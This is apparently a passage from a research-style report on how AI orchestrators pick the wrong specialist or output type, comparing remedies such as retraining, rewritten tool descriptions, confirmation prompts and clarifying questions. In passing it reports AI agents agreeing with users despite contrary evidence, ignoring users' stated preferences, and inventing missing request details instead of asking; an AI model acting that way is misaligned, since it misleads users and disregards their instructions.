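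Mittal and colleagues tested whether the failures people complain about most are also the ones they experience most often. They showed 73 frequent users of AI agents short descriptions of failures and asked whether each had happened to them. Each participant judged five of the 23 categories, so each category received 14 to 17 answers. The ranking of failures by how often people had experienced them was almost unrelated to the ranking by number of Reddit reports, with a correlation of 0.031, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

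| Failure | Share of failures reported on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user despite contrary evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Exposure of private information made up a larger share of the Reddit reports, although far fewer participants had experienced it. People may be more likely to write about a shocking failure than a familiar one.

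Asking people to recall failures did not work much better. Before seeing any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. Thirteen of 16 people recognised excessive flattery or apology when they read a description, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A survey about unwanted output types would therefore work better if it showed concrete examples instead of asking for general complaints.

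Even the answers to those descriptions record only whether a person has ever experienced a failure, not how often failures occur, and heavy users have had more opportunities to experience one. Most participants were software engineers or researchers, who may use agents differently from people who want a sales summary or a picture.

Some mistakes are also easier to notice than others. Some users who get text may not realise that the assistant could have made a chart. Suppose the sales assistant sends 100 unwanted pictures and 100 unwanted text answers, and 20% of people complain about the pictures but only 1% about the text. The company would receive 20 complaints about pictures and one about text, and might conclude that its router mostly errs towards pictures, even though both errors are equally common.

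Users can also fail to notice errors in an output of the right type. Across the 60 sessions that Lee and colleagues studied, participants tried to check the data only three times, even though many charts were flawed. A company that counted complaints would learn little about the choices its assistant makes without telling anyone.

Complaints can become less frequent even if the system does not improve. The 62 conversations in which users asked the text-only assistant for a picture or other non-text output each came from a different internet address, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a rough stand-in for an individual user. By contrast, among addresses from which users asked the assistant to read web pages, 18% had such requests in more than one conversation. People who saw that the assistant could not draw may have learned to stop asking, or they may have stopped using it, and the requests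 would disappear from the log in either case.

Changes in the mix of complaints are also hard to interpret. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent did not follow instructions or the expected plan fell from 31% to 21%. Models may have become better at following instructions, as Mittal and colleagues suggest. But the share would also fall if the number of these failures stayed the same while people reported more of other kinds, and reports of agents wasting time and money made up a growing share.

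Acharya and colleagues' test found 12 errors in 120 requests. Complaints cannot give such a rate because the total number of requests is unknown, but language models wrote the requests in the test. To measure the rate in real use, a developer could draw a random sample of all delegations and ask each user, straight after the result arrived, what type of output they had wanted. Mittal and colleagues suggest a simpler tool that lets users flag unexpected behaviour as it happens. It would collect more cases than a forum does, but would still miss problems that users do not notice or do not bother to report.

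## Trials of better instructions, descriptions and training

Developers can try to prevent mis-delegation without changing the user interface by rewriting the orchestrator's instructions, rewriting the agent descriptions it chooses from, or training the model on examples of good choices. Most published trials of these remedies measured something close to mis-delegation rather than how often the output was the wrong type. In several trials, a remedy for one mistake made the opposite mistake more common.

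### Training a model to open a document

Canvas, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2024, was a separate window for editing text or code beside the chat. The underlying model, GPT-4o, had to decide whether to open a canvas or give an ordinary reply. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) is one of the few published accounts of training a model to make this kind of choice. The model was supposed to open a canvas for "Write a blog post about the history of coffee beans" but not for "Help me cook a new recipe for dinner".

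According to *Training the Canvas*, an OpenAI lesson on the DeepLearning.AI site, the team specified the behaviour they wanted, built tests for it, and tried prompting before training the model. The training examples were synthetic, and some came from a stronger model, o1-preview. The trained model scored 83% on triggering for writing tasks and 94% for coding tasks.

A model that opens documents more readily will open more of the ones users want, but also more that they don't want. OpenAI accepted this for writing, where it considered opening a canvas when it was needed more important than leaving it closed when it wasn't. For coding, it biased the model against opening a canvas to avoid disrupting its "power users". Both choices fit the decision model, in which the best guess depends on how bad each mistake would be.

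The baseline was GPT-4o without this training, given only written instructions. OpenAI reports no score for it, so readers cannot tell from the 83% and 94% alone how much the training added. OpenAI also warns that the baseline depended heavily on the prompt. With different instructions, GPT-4o might still do badly but make different mistakes, such as being equally inaccurate on writing and coding. Comparing training with prompting therefore partly tests how good the prompt was.

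ChatGPT also had written rules about canvas, according to an unofficial copy of its instructions on PromptHub. If unsure whether to create a document, the model should lean towards not creating one, because a document "can be surprising for users". If the user expects a chart or a table, the model should use the Python tool instead. This rule routes requests by output type, but the model can follow it only if it can tell that the user expects a chart or a table.

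Some users still got documents they did not want. In *Canvas opens automatically*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported that canvas kept opening after they had switched it off. In a later post, *Add Global On/Off Toggles for Canvas and Writing Blocks*, a user reported that ChatGPT sometimes used canvas even after they had asked it not to in both its custom instructions and its memory. These are individual complaints and give no failure rate.

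OpenAI has since replaced canvas. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, it removed the feature from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking in May 2026 and left it available to paying users for a limited time through older models. ChatGPT now puts drafts and code in editable blocks inside its replies. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* says the model may use a writing block for text that the user is likely to revise or reuse. The model still has to guess what the user wants, but a wrong guess is probably less disruptive because the text stays in the conversation.

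### Separating descriptions that overlap

Rewriting a description costs much less than training a model. In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026) measured how rewriting affected routing, which the builders of the chemistry assistant did not do. They tested it on a working assistant for group chats at Microsoft, which had nine skills, including people search, email and document generation. The router confused two skills when their descriptions were nearly identical. In one example, it sent a request meant for the manager-lookup skill to the general people search.

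The team automated the repair with a language model, which writes a description from the skill's name. The router then assigns labelled requests to skills. The model is then given the requests the skill wrongly received and those it missed, and rewrites the description to separate them. The team replaced one skill's description at a time and measured routing on 372 test requests.

| How the description was written | Average F1 |
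|---|---|
| By developers, tuned by hand | 79.4% |
| By a model, from the skill's name only | 78.4% |
| By a model, with one rewrite based on mistakes | 79.2% |
| By a model, with up to ten rewrites | 79.2% |

One rewrite did about as well as manual tuning. For the one skill the team timed, the automated process took 3.8 minutes, compared with 120 for manual tuning. The differences in the table are small partly because eight of the nine descriptions stayed the same in each test.

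The gains were larger in a separate test on ToolBench, a collection of about 16,000 tools, where software first had to find 20 candidates for each request. Rewriting the descriptions raised F1 by about 4.5 points, from about 70%. When the router chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, the starting score was about 91% and rewriting added less than one point. On these short lists, descriptions that a model wrote without seeing any mistakes were slightly worse than the original placeholder text. A company with four specialists has a short list, so its developers should collect real routing mistakes before asking a model to improve the descriptions.

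Zhou and colleagues argue that no rewrite can separate two skills whose jobs really overlap. The argument is logically sound, but their two examples are weak evidence for it. The examples are a skill that retrieves internal knowledge, including facts about people, and one that writes plans that look much like status reports. Rewriting raised F1 on the training requests by 31 and 28 points, but they report that neither rewrite beat the manual description on the test requests. In their results table, however, both are slightly ahead, at 81.0% and 79.7% against 79.4%. The test score also covers all nine skills, so a large improvement in one of them would change it only a little.

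### Wording, input fields and list order

Descriptions can also influence the choice when there is no confusion to clear up. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models sets of tools that could all do the requested job. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to tools.) The tools in each set differed in a single detail, which was the server's name, the tool's name, its description or its input fields. The researchers also varied the order of the list, and modelled the probability of choosing tool i as

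P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

where xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the version of the detail under test and 0 if it has the alternative. β measures the effect of that detail and γᵢ the effect of being in position i.

For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool to file a software issue, the β for a fuller description, which explained the tool's inputs or what it returns, was 1.72. If one of three tools has the fuller description and position has no effect, this β implies that Claude would choose that tool with probability e^1.72 / (e^1.72 + 2), or about 74%. Without the fuller description, the probability would be 33%. Of 30 such estimates across models and tasks, 21 were clearly positive and none was clearly negative.

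Input fields usually had an even larger effect. Models chose an email tool 1–10% of the time when its "to" field was renamed "recipient_id" and the alternative kept "to". When the field was renamed "receiver" instead, they chose the tool 35–51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the models used the fields to judge whether a tool suited the request, and that "recipient_id" looked like it required an identifier rather than an email address. A field called "chart_type" or "slide_count" might similarly help an orchestrator recognise a specialist's output type, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

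When the tools differed only in their names, the models often chose whichever was listed first. But when the request was to copy in another recipient and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. List order therefore probably matters most for vague requests, which give the model little else to base its choice on.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found that list order affects which tool a model chooses. When the listings were identical, two small models chose the first-listed tool 72 percentage points more often than the other. But when one listing praised a tool whose stated limit was too low for the request, one of these models strongly favoured the second position instead. Putting the safest specialist first is therefore not a reliable way to make it the default.

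Promotional wording can also make models choose a tool more often. In an exploratory test with five tools, three models always chose the one with the most sales language, and Claude chose it 47% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it up to ten times as often. A developer who writes that the slide specialist makes "beautiful, comprehensive presentations for any topic" may get more slide decks than users want.

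The tools in most of these tests were interchangeable, so a biased choice did not harm the user. With specialists that return different output types, the same bias could cause mis-delegation. Developers could check for it with the procedure from *BiasBusters* (2025), which ran each request five times, rotating a list of five tools by one place each time. If the sales request goes to the chart specialist only when that specialist is at the top, the order of the list is affecting the choice.

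The position of a tool's description in the prompt also affects how often a model calls the tool. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, moving the description into the system message made Qwen3-8B call the tool every time on questions about molecules, regardless of wording. The same change made Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to wording, widening the gap between its highest and lowest call rates from 22 to 52 percentage points.

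They also found that a sentence about the format of the answer can affect whether a model uses a tool at all. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate varied by at least 97 percentage points between wordings of the same question, but the variation disappeared when every wording ended with the same sentence about format. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, however, the variation rose from 10 points to 21. Developers who add a standard sentence about format to every request should check whether it changes the routing.

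### Descriptions in advance or on demand

An orchestrator can have every recipient's description in its prompt from the start or look descriptions up when it needs them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with 11 models, each of which could hand part of a task to any of the others. The best recipient was defined as the model with the highest pass rate on the relevant skill in earlier tasks.

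| What the orchestrator had | Delegations | Sent to the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Ratings based on public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Summaries by two other models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| Measured pass rates, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Measured pass rates, on demand only | 122 | 29.5% |

Descriptions with ratings based on vendors' documents and public leaderboards did worse than names alone, while descriptions with a measured record did better. For a sales assistant, a measured record might include how often users kept the chart specialist's charts, and for which requests.

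Gao and colleagues recommend providing descriptions on demand, but the evidence for this is weaker. The last two rows of the table compare the same pass rates with and without a copy of the descriptions in the prompt, and they differ by 8.7 points. With so few delegations, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 18 points, even if every delegation is treated as independent. The orchestrators also delegated much less often when they had to look descriptions up than when they had only names. Delegations to the best model fell from 48 to about 36, while delegations to other models fell from about 291 to 86. Having to look descriptions up may therefore have discouraged poor delegations more than it improved the choice of recipient.

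Better choices did not raise average task quality, which was about the same in all five conditions. Delegation was rare, so it had little chance to affect the average. *DecisionBench* measures whether an orchestrator picks the most capable model for a subtask, and all the candidates were general-purpose language models. An orchestrator that sent every subtask to the most capable model could still give a user a report when they wanted a chart.

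### Specialised agents and rules for delegating

Another remedy is to give the orchestrator rules about when to delegate, with examples. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included both in every set-up that could delegate, so it cannot measure how much they help. It does measure the effect of making the agents themselves more specific.

The benchmark has 166 office and research tasks. The researchers judged that 89 of them would benefit from delegation and that a single agent could handle the other 77 efficiently. In one set-up, the orchestrator could call a general "Explorer" or "Coder". In another, it could instead call six specialists with names such as "Financial-Market-Analyst" and "Office-Report-Builder". DeepSeek V4 Flash was the model throughout. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

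| Set-up | Missed delegations (of 89) | Needless delegations (of 77) | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agents | 47 (52.8%) | 7 (9.0%) | 54 |
| Specialised agents | 15 (16.8%) | 44 (57.1%) | 59 |
| General agents, compulsory planning step | 14 (15.7%) | 47 (61.0%) | 61 |
| General agents, correct plan supplied | 2 (2.2%) | 1 (1.3%) | 3 |

With specialised agents, the orchestrator delegated much more often, whether or not the task called for it. Missed delegations fell by two thirds, but the total number of mistakes rose slightly. Ding and colleagues still recommend specialised agents because they scored higher on the benchmark's overall index (20.8%, against 11.6% for general agents). Needless delegations lower that index, but this was outweighed because the orchestrator made 56% of the delegations in the annotated plans, against 19% with general agents. In a chat assistant, a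 needless delegation might produce a slide deck for someone who asked a simple question, so a developer could reasonably prefer general agents.

Models also responded very differently to the specialised set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks that did not need delegation and failed to delegate on 7.8% of those that did. For MiniMax-M3, the figures were 9.0% and 79.7%. A rule that encourages delegation might therefore help MiniMax-M3 but make GPT-5.6 Sol worse. Stojanovska and colleagues also found that one added instruction helped GPT-5 and harmed gpt-oss-120b. Developers who change the underlying model should therefore test their instructions again.

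### Inferring intent from a vague request

The trials so far mostly used clear requests. Li and Du (2025), in *JAUNT*, used a language model to make requests vague, then tested a router on them. Some lacked details ("Book me a flight"), some had unclear references ("Check that site again"), some used terms loosely, and some mixed unrelated tasks.

JAUNT, the router, works in three steps.

1. A language model rewrites the request as a short description of the kind of tool it needs. Software compares this with the descriptions of the available servers, then compares the original request with the tools on the closest servers.
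2. The system predicts how long each candidate tool will take, using a weighted average of recent and older response times.
3. A language model chooses a tool, taking into account the request and its tone, the match scores, the predicted delays, and a profile of how much the user values speed and accuracy.

The profile can change which tool is best. Li and Du score a tool's result as w₂Q − w₁ ln(1 + L/L₀) if it succeeds and −w₁ ln(1 + L/L₀) if it fails. Q is the value of a success, L is the delay and L₀ is a reference delay for the task. The weights w₁ and w₂ represent how much the user cares about speed and accuracy, respectively.

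Suppose Q is 10. A nearly instant tool succeeds 60% of the time, and a slower tool, which takes three times the reference delay, succeeds 95% of the time. For an impatient user with w₁ = 9 and w₂ = 3, the expected score is 18 with the fast tool and 16 with the slow one. For a careful user with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 9, it is 54 with the fast tool and about 83 with the slow one.

JAUNT had the highest or nearly the highest score for all four user types shown. A simpler version that always chose the fastest candidate slightly beat it for two of those types, but that version's accuracy for one individual user was only 0.03. Keeping the profile up to date gave higher and steadier scores.

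The experiment does not show how well JAUNT resolves vagueness, because it does not compare vague and clear versions of the same requests and its main score combines success with delay. The benchmark also makes it easier than usual to infer what a user values. A language model wrote each request in a tone based on the same two weights that the score uses, so impatient users in the test always sound impatient, while real users may be curt and still want a careful answer.

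The vague requests also had to keep their core intent so that a tool could still satisfy them, and they did not leave the output type open. For example, someone who types "Book me a flight" without a destination clearly wants a booking. The profile covers speed and accuracy, so the orchestrator could not learn from it whether a sales manager prefers text or charts. But the profile could also store the person's role and earlier format choices, information that helped GPT-4o in the survey by Luera and colleagues.

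### New descriptions for the sales request

In the running example, the orchestrator chooses between four specialists based on their short descriptions. A developer could rewrite the descriptions to state what each specialist returns and when to use it.

| Specialist | Original description | Rewritten description |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer | Answers questions about business data | Returns a few sentences with the main figures. Use this if the user names no format. |
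| Chart | Draws charts | Returns a chart of real company data. Use this if the user asks for a chart, graph or plot. |
| Slide deck | Builds slide decks | Returns a presentation file. Use this only if the user mentions slides or a presentation. |
| Image | Creates images | Returns an illustration with no real data. Do not use this to show business figures. |

The request "Show me how sales went last quarter" doesn't specify a format, so an orchestrator that follows the new descriptions will answer in text. In a hybrid router, the developer would also have to remove any keyword rule that sends requests containing "show" to the chart specialist.

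Suppose that, with the original descriptions, the router chose text on 40% of runs, a chart on 35%, a slide deck on 15% and an image on 10%. As before, half of the users want text, 30% a chart and 20% a deck. The router would be right 33.5% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.2). With the new descriptions it always chooses text, so it is right 50% of the time.

The saving in users' time could be much greater. If an unwanted text answer wastes 10 seconds and any other unwanted output wastes 120 seconds, the original router wastes an average of about 58 seconds per request. The new one wastes an average of 5 seconds because its mistakes are now unwanted text answers.

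Some users are also worse off after the change, though this is easy to miss in these invented figures. People who wanted a chart used to get one on 35% of attempts without asking for it. Now they get text every time unless they ask for a chart.

### Information that the request lacks

Rewriting the description further would not get this router's error rate below the 50% limit from the decision model, because a new description applies equally to everyone who types the sales request. It can change which users get what they want and stop the choice from varying between runs, but it adds no information about the person asking. Training has the same limit, because learning what most people mean by "show me" gives the model a better default but doesn't tell it what a particular user means.

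This is also why the overlap that Zhou and colleagues describe is hard to remove here. The text, chart and slide specialists do different jobs and could have distinct descriptions, but they would still overlap because any of them could satisfy the request.

Models can make good use of the missing information when it is available. In the MS-Eval trial, supplying the correct plan reduced the orchestrator's mistakes about when to delegate from 54 to 3, with the same model and the same general agents. That plan came from annotators who had studied each task. A working system has no such annotators, but it may have other information, such as the user's role, saved preferences or earlier choices. Developers could instruct the orchestrator to check these before applying the default, though the complaints about canvas suggest that they would then need to test whether the model follows the user's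 preferences.

An instruction can also tell the orchestrator to ask the user for clarification. According to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, GPT-6.2 Astra may already propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The same guide advises developers to let the model make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks. Wording can therefore make a model more or less likely to check with the user, but the user still has to supply the missing information.

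## Trials of interface changes: explicit choice, confirmation and questions

An interface can let users supply the output type that their request leaves out, though some ways of doing this take more effort than others. The table shows what each might look like for someone who types "Show me how sales went last quarter".

| Method | What the user sees or does |
|---|---|
| Naming the specialist or output type | Types "@chart" or clicks a "Chart" button |
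| Confirming a proposed choice | Answers yes or no to "Draw a chart?" |
| Answering a question | Picks from "Would you like a short answer, a chart or slides?" |
| Editing a plan | Reads "1. Fetch sales data. 2. Build eight slides" and changes the second step |
| Choosing among interpretations | Receives a text answer and a chart, and uses whichever suits |

Researchers have tried versions of all five interface changes. In most of the trials, the output type was already settled, so the results are only indirect evidence about mis-delegation.

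### Naming the specialist

*Scriptorium* (Pirmoradi, Momeni and colleagues, 2026) describes a library search tool from the University of Regina in Canada. The tool has seven specialist agents for jobs such as summarizing papers, formatting references and suggesting new searches. Users can name the specialist they want but don't have to.

1. If the message contains an agent's name after an @ sign, such as "@clio" for references, ordinary code sends it straight to that agent. Users who forget the name can type the job instead, as in "@citations".
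2. Otherwise, a manager model reads the message and a short list of rules, one of which sends requests about references to CLIO. It returns either an agent with a confidence score or a decision to ask.
3. If the confidence is below 0.7, the manager asks the user to clarify and lists all the active agents.
4. If the call to the manager model fails, a keyword router takes over. If no keyword matches, the user sees the same list of agents.
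5. Before the chosen agent runs, code checks that it has the material it needs. The summarizing agent, for example, refuses to start unless the user has attached a document.

The last step can catch some wrong choices, including the user's own.

Under the cost model, a threshold of 0.7 is right if a question takes 30% as much time as a wrong delegation wastes, for example 9 seconds against 30. That ratio is plausible for agents that mostly return about a hundred words of text. The threshold would be too low for the sales assistant, where a question takes 10 seconds and a wrong artefact wastes 120. At 80% confidence, the router would guess instead of asking, and would waste 24 seconds on average.

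The threshold also works only if the confidence is calibrated. In Scriptorium, the model estimates its own confidence, and that estimate may be too high. The manager receives only the latest message, so it has little information to work with when a user types "Now do the same for the other paper".

How well this works for users is not yet known. Pirmoradi and colleagues were still designing their user study when they published the report. They plan to examine which agents people call and whether people trust these agents more than a single assistant, but their stated aims don't include measuring how often the manager chooses wrongly.

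In an older study, *One Agent Too Many*, Clarke, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) found that people disliked having to pick an agent. They gave 19 participants two voice interfaces to the same four assistants (Amazon Alexa, Google Assistant, SoundHound's Houndify and Ford's Adasa). In one, participants clicked an assistant before asking a question. The other sent the question to all four assistants and played the reply closest in meaning to the question.

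| | One entry point | Picking an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 86 | 56 |
| Requests answered correctly | 71% | 57% |
| Participants' rating of this way of choosing, out of 10 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

One participant found it hard to pick an assistant "because I don't know what each assistant is capable of". Nobody had been familiar with Adasa before the study, and only one person knew Houndify. The assistants' names didn't indicate what they did, whereas people who want a chart know what a chart is. The study is therefore a good reason not to make users learn agents' names, but weak evidence against offering a button marked "Chart".

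The single entry point also saw all four replies before choosing, an advantage most orchestrators lack. In a separate test, it returned a reply such as "I'm not sure" only 3.75% of the time, compared with 30–56% for the individual assistants. To copy this method, the sales assistant would have to build a slide deck for every request. Even then, comparing each result with the question would not show whether the user wanted text or slides.

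The participants who picked an assistant also had to do so every time. A compulsory choice wastes time on requests that were already clear. An optional button avoids this delay, but it helps only users who notice it and know what they want before they ask.

### Confirming a proposed choice

A system can instead propose a specialist and let the user accept or reject the proposal. To avoid asking every time, it has to detect when its proposal is doubtful. Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, shows that detecting doubtful proposals is a different problem from finding the best candidate.

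Lee tested an on-device assistant that can perform 70 local actions. Lee wrote the 600 test requests, half in Korean and half in English. Of these, 330 called for a local action and 150 needed a remote server. The rest were small talk or lacked a required detail.

Simple software chose an action by comparing the characters in the request with those in each action's description. It found the right action for 162 of 164 requests worded like the description, but for only 85 of 166 paraphrased requests. The software always returned the closest description, even when no action was suitable. Used alone, it sent 134 of the 150 server requests to a local action. Such mistakes can do harm, since 51 of the 70 actions change something on the device.

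Abstaining when the best match had a low score worked poorly because a paraphrased request for a real action can score as low as a request that no action fits. A classifier that used the match scores and the length of the request separated these two groups with a score of only 0.697, where 0.5 is again chance. An encoder, a small neural network that compares meanings, reached 0.806. Lee therefore used the encoder to decide whether any action applied and the simple software to choose one. With this check, only 12 of the 150 server requests went to a local action.

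The encoder's score also determined when the assistant asked for confirmation. It did so for the 57 of 600 requests whose scores were in a middle range, proposing its best candidate and then, if the user said no, one alternative. If the user rejected both, it sent the request to the server. With a simulated user who always pressed the right button, accuracy rose from 0.592 (355 correct requests) to 0.645 (387). The first proposal was right for only about 21 of the 57 requests.

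Lee also describes simulated users who press the right button 90% or 80% of the time, but reports accuracy only for the perfect user. The simulation's rules are enough to calculate a lower limit on accuracy for the other two.

| Right button pressed | Accepts a correct first proposal | Rejects two wrong proposals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% | 100% | 0.645 (reported) |
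| 90% | 90% | 81% | At least 0.62 (calculated) |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | At least 0.61 (calculated) |

The calculated figures assume that the same 57 requests lead to a confirmation and that all 57 would have succeeded with a perfect user. Confirmation should improve average accuracy even with a user who answers correctly only 80% of the time. But when both proposals are wrong, this user would approve one of them 36% of the time, and the assistant would do something the user hadn't asked for. Real people may also make more systematic mistakes, such as always pressing yes out of habit.

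The encoder detects requests that no action fits, but the sales request fits several specialists. Confirmation is also inefficient when several types are likely. If the sales assistant proposed text and then a chart, half of users would accept text at once and half would see both proposals, for an average of 1.5 questions. The 20% who want slides would still not have been offered them. A single question listing the options is quicker. Confirmation makes more sense when one type is very likely, or just before a step that takes a lot of time or compute, such as building a slide deck.

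### Asking a question first

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents at Google DeepMind that ask questions before generating a picture. The agents can represent what the user might want as a list of objects and details, each with a probability and an importance score. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, an agent might estimate a 35% chance that the picture should include a fork. One version asks about the item with the highest product of uncertainty and importance, so it would ask about the cuisine before the type of wood.

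In the main test, a language model played the user and answered questions about a target picture for 15 rounds. The researchers then scored how well the generated picture matched a full description of the target, with 1 as a perfect match. On three sets of pictures, the best agent scored 0.78, 0.66 and 0.96, while a generator that asked no questions scored 0.30, 0.37 and 0.35. The researchers plotted progress on one of these sets, and the score there stopped improving after about ten questions.

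Hahn and colleagues report that human raters ranked an agent's picture first in more than 80% of cases, but the preference was weaker than that figure suggests. Raters ranked four pictures, three from agents that asked questions and one from the generator that didn't, so random ranking would put an agent's picture first 75% of the time. The generator's picture came first for content in 13–22% of cases, not far below the 25% expected by chance, and for style in 3–16%, a clearer difference.

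Raters found problems in up to 14% of the agents' questions, such as excessive length or failing to gather new information. One agent asked whether the picture should include a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could help, though they were judging a proposed feature. The agents' questions would not help people who complain about unwanted images, because the agents ask them only after the user has requested a picture.

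*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that questions can also make people less careful. In its experiment, 180 people received advice on everyday decisions, such as buying and installing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, while the others received advice straight away, based on randomly chosen preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which contained a planted mistake that broke a stated requirement, such as a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

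| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Answers that led to a request for a different preference | 19% | 11% |
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions were happier and had less to correct, and only 17% of them agreed that the questions took extra effort. But they also accepted more faulty answers, especially when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%, against 43% for other mistakes). For example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves received advice that matched this choice, which may have made the rest of the paragraph seem right too. Zheng and colleagues could not separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a personalised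 answer.

A manager who has just chosen "chart" might likewise check the chart's figures less carefully, though the experiment did not cover questions about output type. Developers who test such a question should still count errors in the artefacts that users accept, since users could be more satisfied while missing more errors.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied software tasks with a simulated user and found that performance often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more questions. The extra replies included irrelevant or unusable information, which offset what the agent learned from them.

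Instructions alone may not teach a model to ask well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method, CIGAsk, uses two rewards. One depends on whether the request was really ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helped:

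log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the question is too vague to change the probability, the reward is zero. An orchestrator can fairly easily write a useful question about output type by listing the available types, but knowing when to ask is probably harder.

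### Editing a plan

Some agents show users a plan that the users can edit. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such edits helped an agent that carries out tasks on websites, such as searching for flights. Six employees of a large company each studied three failed attempts, using a screen recording and the agent's plan, and then edited the plans.

The agent succeeded 68.1% of the time with the unedited plans, and participants' changes raised this by only about 5.4 percentage points. For each task, participants spent about five minutes finding the problem and another five fixing the plan, and one said of a task that they could have done it themselves by then.

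Most of the failures were small slips. In one, the agent tried to add adults to a hotel booking by clicking the "+" beside "Children". Such slips are hard to prevent by rewording a plan, but automatic checks seem to help more. Liu and colleagues also had software write plans from the agent's earlier successes and failures, with a check before or after important steps. On 15 tasks, the agent succeeded 70.1% of the time with these plans, compared with 48.6% with ordinary plans.

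A wrong output type should be easier to correct because it would appear in the plan as a single step, such as "Build eight slides". Correct plans helped greatly in the MS-Eval trial, but annotators wrote them. Whether ordinary users would notice and change the wrong step is untested. For the sales request, reading a plan would also take longer than answering "Text, chart or slides?". A plan is more useful for a long task with several decisions.

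### Returning several answers

A model can also answer each plausible interpretation of a request and let the user pick. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to do this for questions about a text and for database queries. Given the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the model writes one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, and labels each with its interpretation.

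The training reward is recall (finding every valid answer) for ambiguous requests and precision (giving no invalid answers) for clear ones. If only recall were rewarded, the model could score well by listing every interpretation it could think of.

The trained model found every valid answer to ambiguous database requests 74.1% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a much larger model that had only written instructions. The trained model also gave unnecessary alternatives. Its precision was 74.7% on clear database requests but only 40.7% on clear questions about a text, where users would often have to sort through the extra answers.

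Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with a system that asks clarifying questions. Their model's answers were closer to the correct ones (a similarity of 83.0, against 75.1) and needed no extra exchange. But the other system used a different underlying model, so the advantage may not come from listing interpretations.

Each of these tests offered alternatives of a single output type, either text or a database query. For the sales request, the method would avoid the 50% limit on guessing, which applies only when the orchestrator returns one type. A text answer with a chart below it would give 80% of users the type they wanted. Some of them would also get something extra, and many of Hearst and Tory's participants preferred text alone. Adding slides would cover everyone but make them all wait for a deck. The method therefore suits output types that are quick to make and easy to ignore.

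### Asking or assuming

All these methods interrupt the user or give them more to read. The orchestrator can instead assume an output type, carry on and tell the user what it assumed.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, its current guide for developers, favours assumptions over questions for most details. One suggested prompt tells the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them. Another tells it to stop and ask only when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it meets a real obstacle, when the user has to make a decision, or when a step is irreversible or destructive. The guide gives no measurements of how well these prompts work.

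It is unclear from the guide whether the model should ask about output type. A slide deck is reversible in that the user can ignore it and ask again, but an unwanted one can still waste two minutes. An orchestrator could also treat the choice between text and slides as the user's. Developers using these prompts would need to specify which output types the model may assume.

Assuming what the user wants is most justified when a wrong guess wastes little time. The sales assistant could answer in two sentences and add, "I can also make a chart or slides." By the earlier estimate, this wastes 5 seconds on average, half as much as asking a question. Some users may also find it easier to say what they want after seeing an answer.

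Asking a clarifying question can prevent mistakes that waste time or can't be undone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that an agent that uses a tool too early may make an irreversible mistake. Even when a mistake can be fixed, asking can save time. If a 20-minute research report has to be redone when the format is wrong, a 10-second question is worth asking whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 0.8%.

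Models also seem to ask too rarely when nobody tells them to. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a benchmark in which ten models asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations got longer. In another benchmark, agents tended to invent the missing details of a request instead of asking for them.

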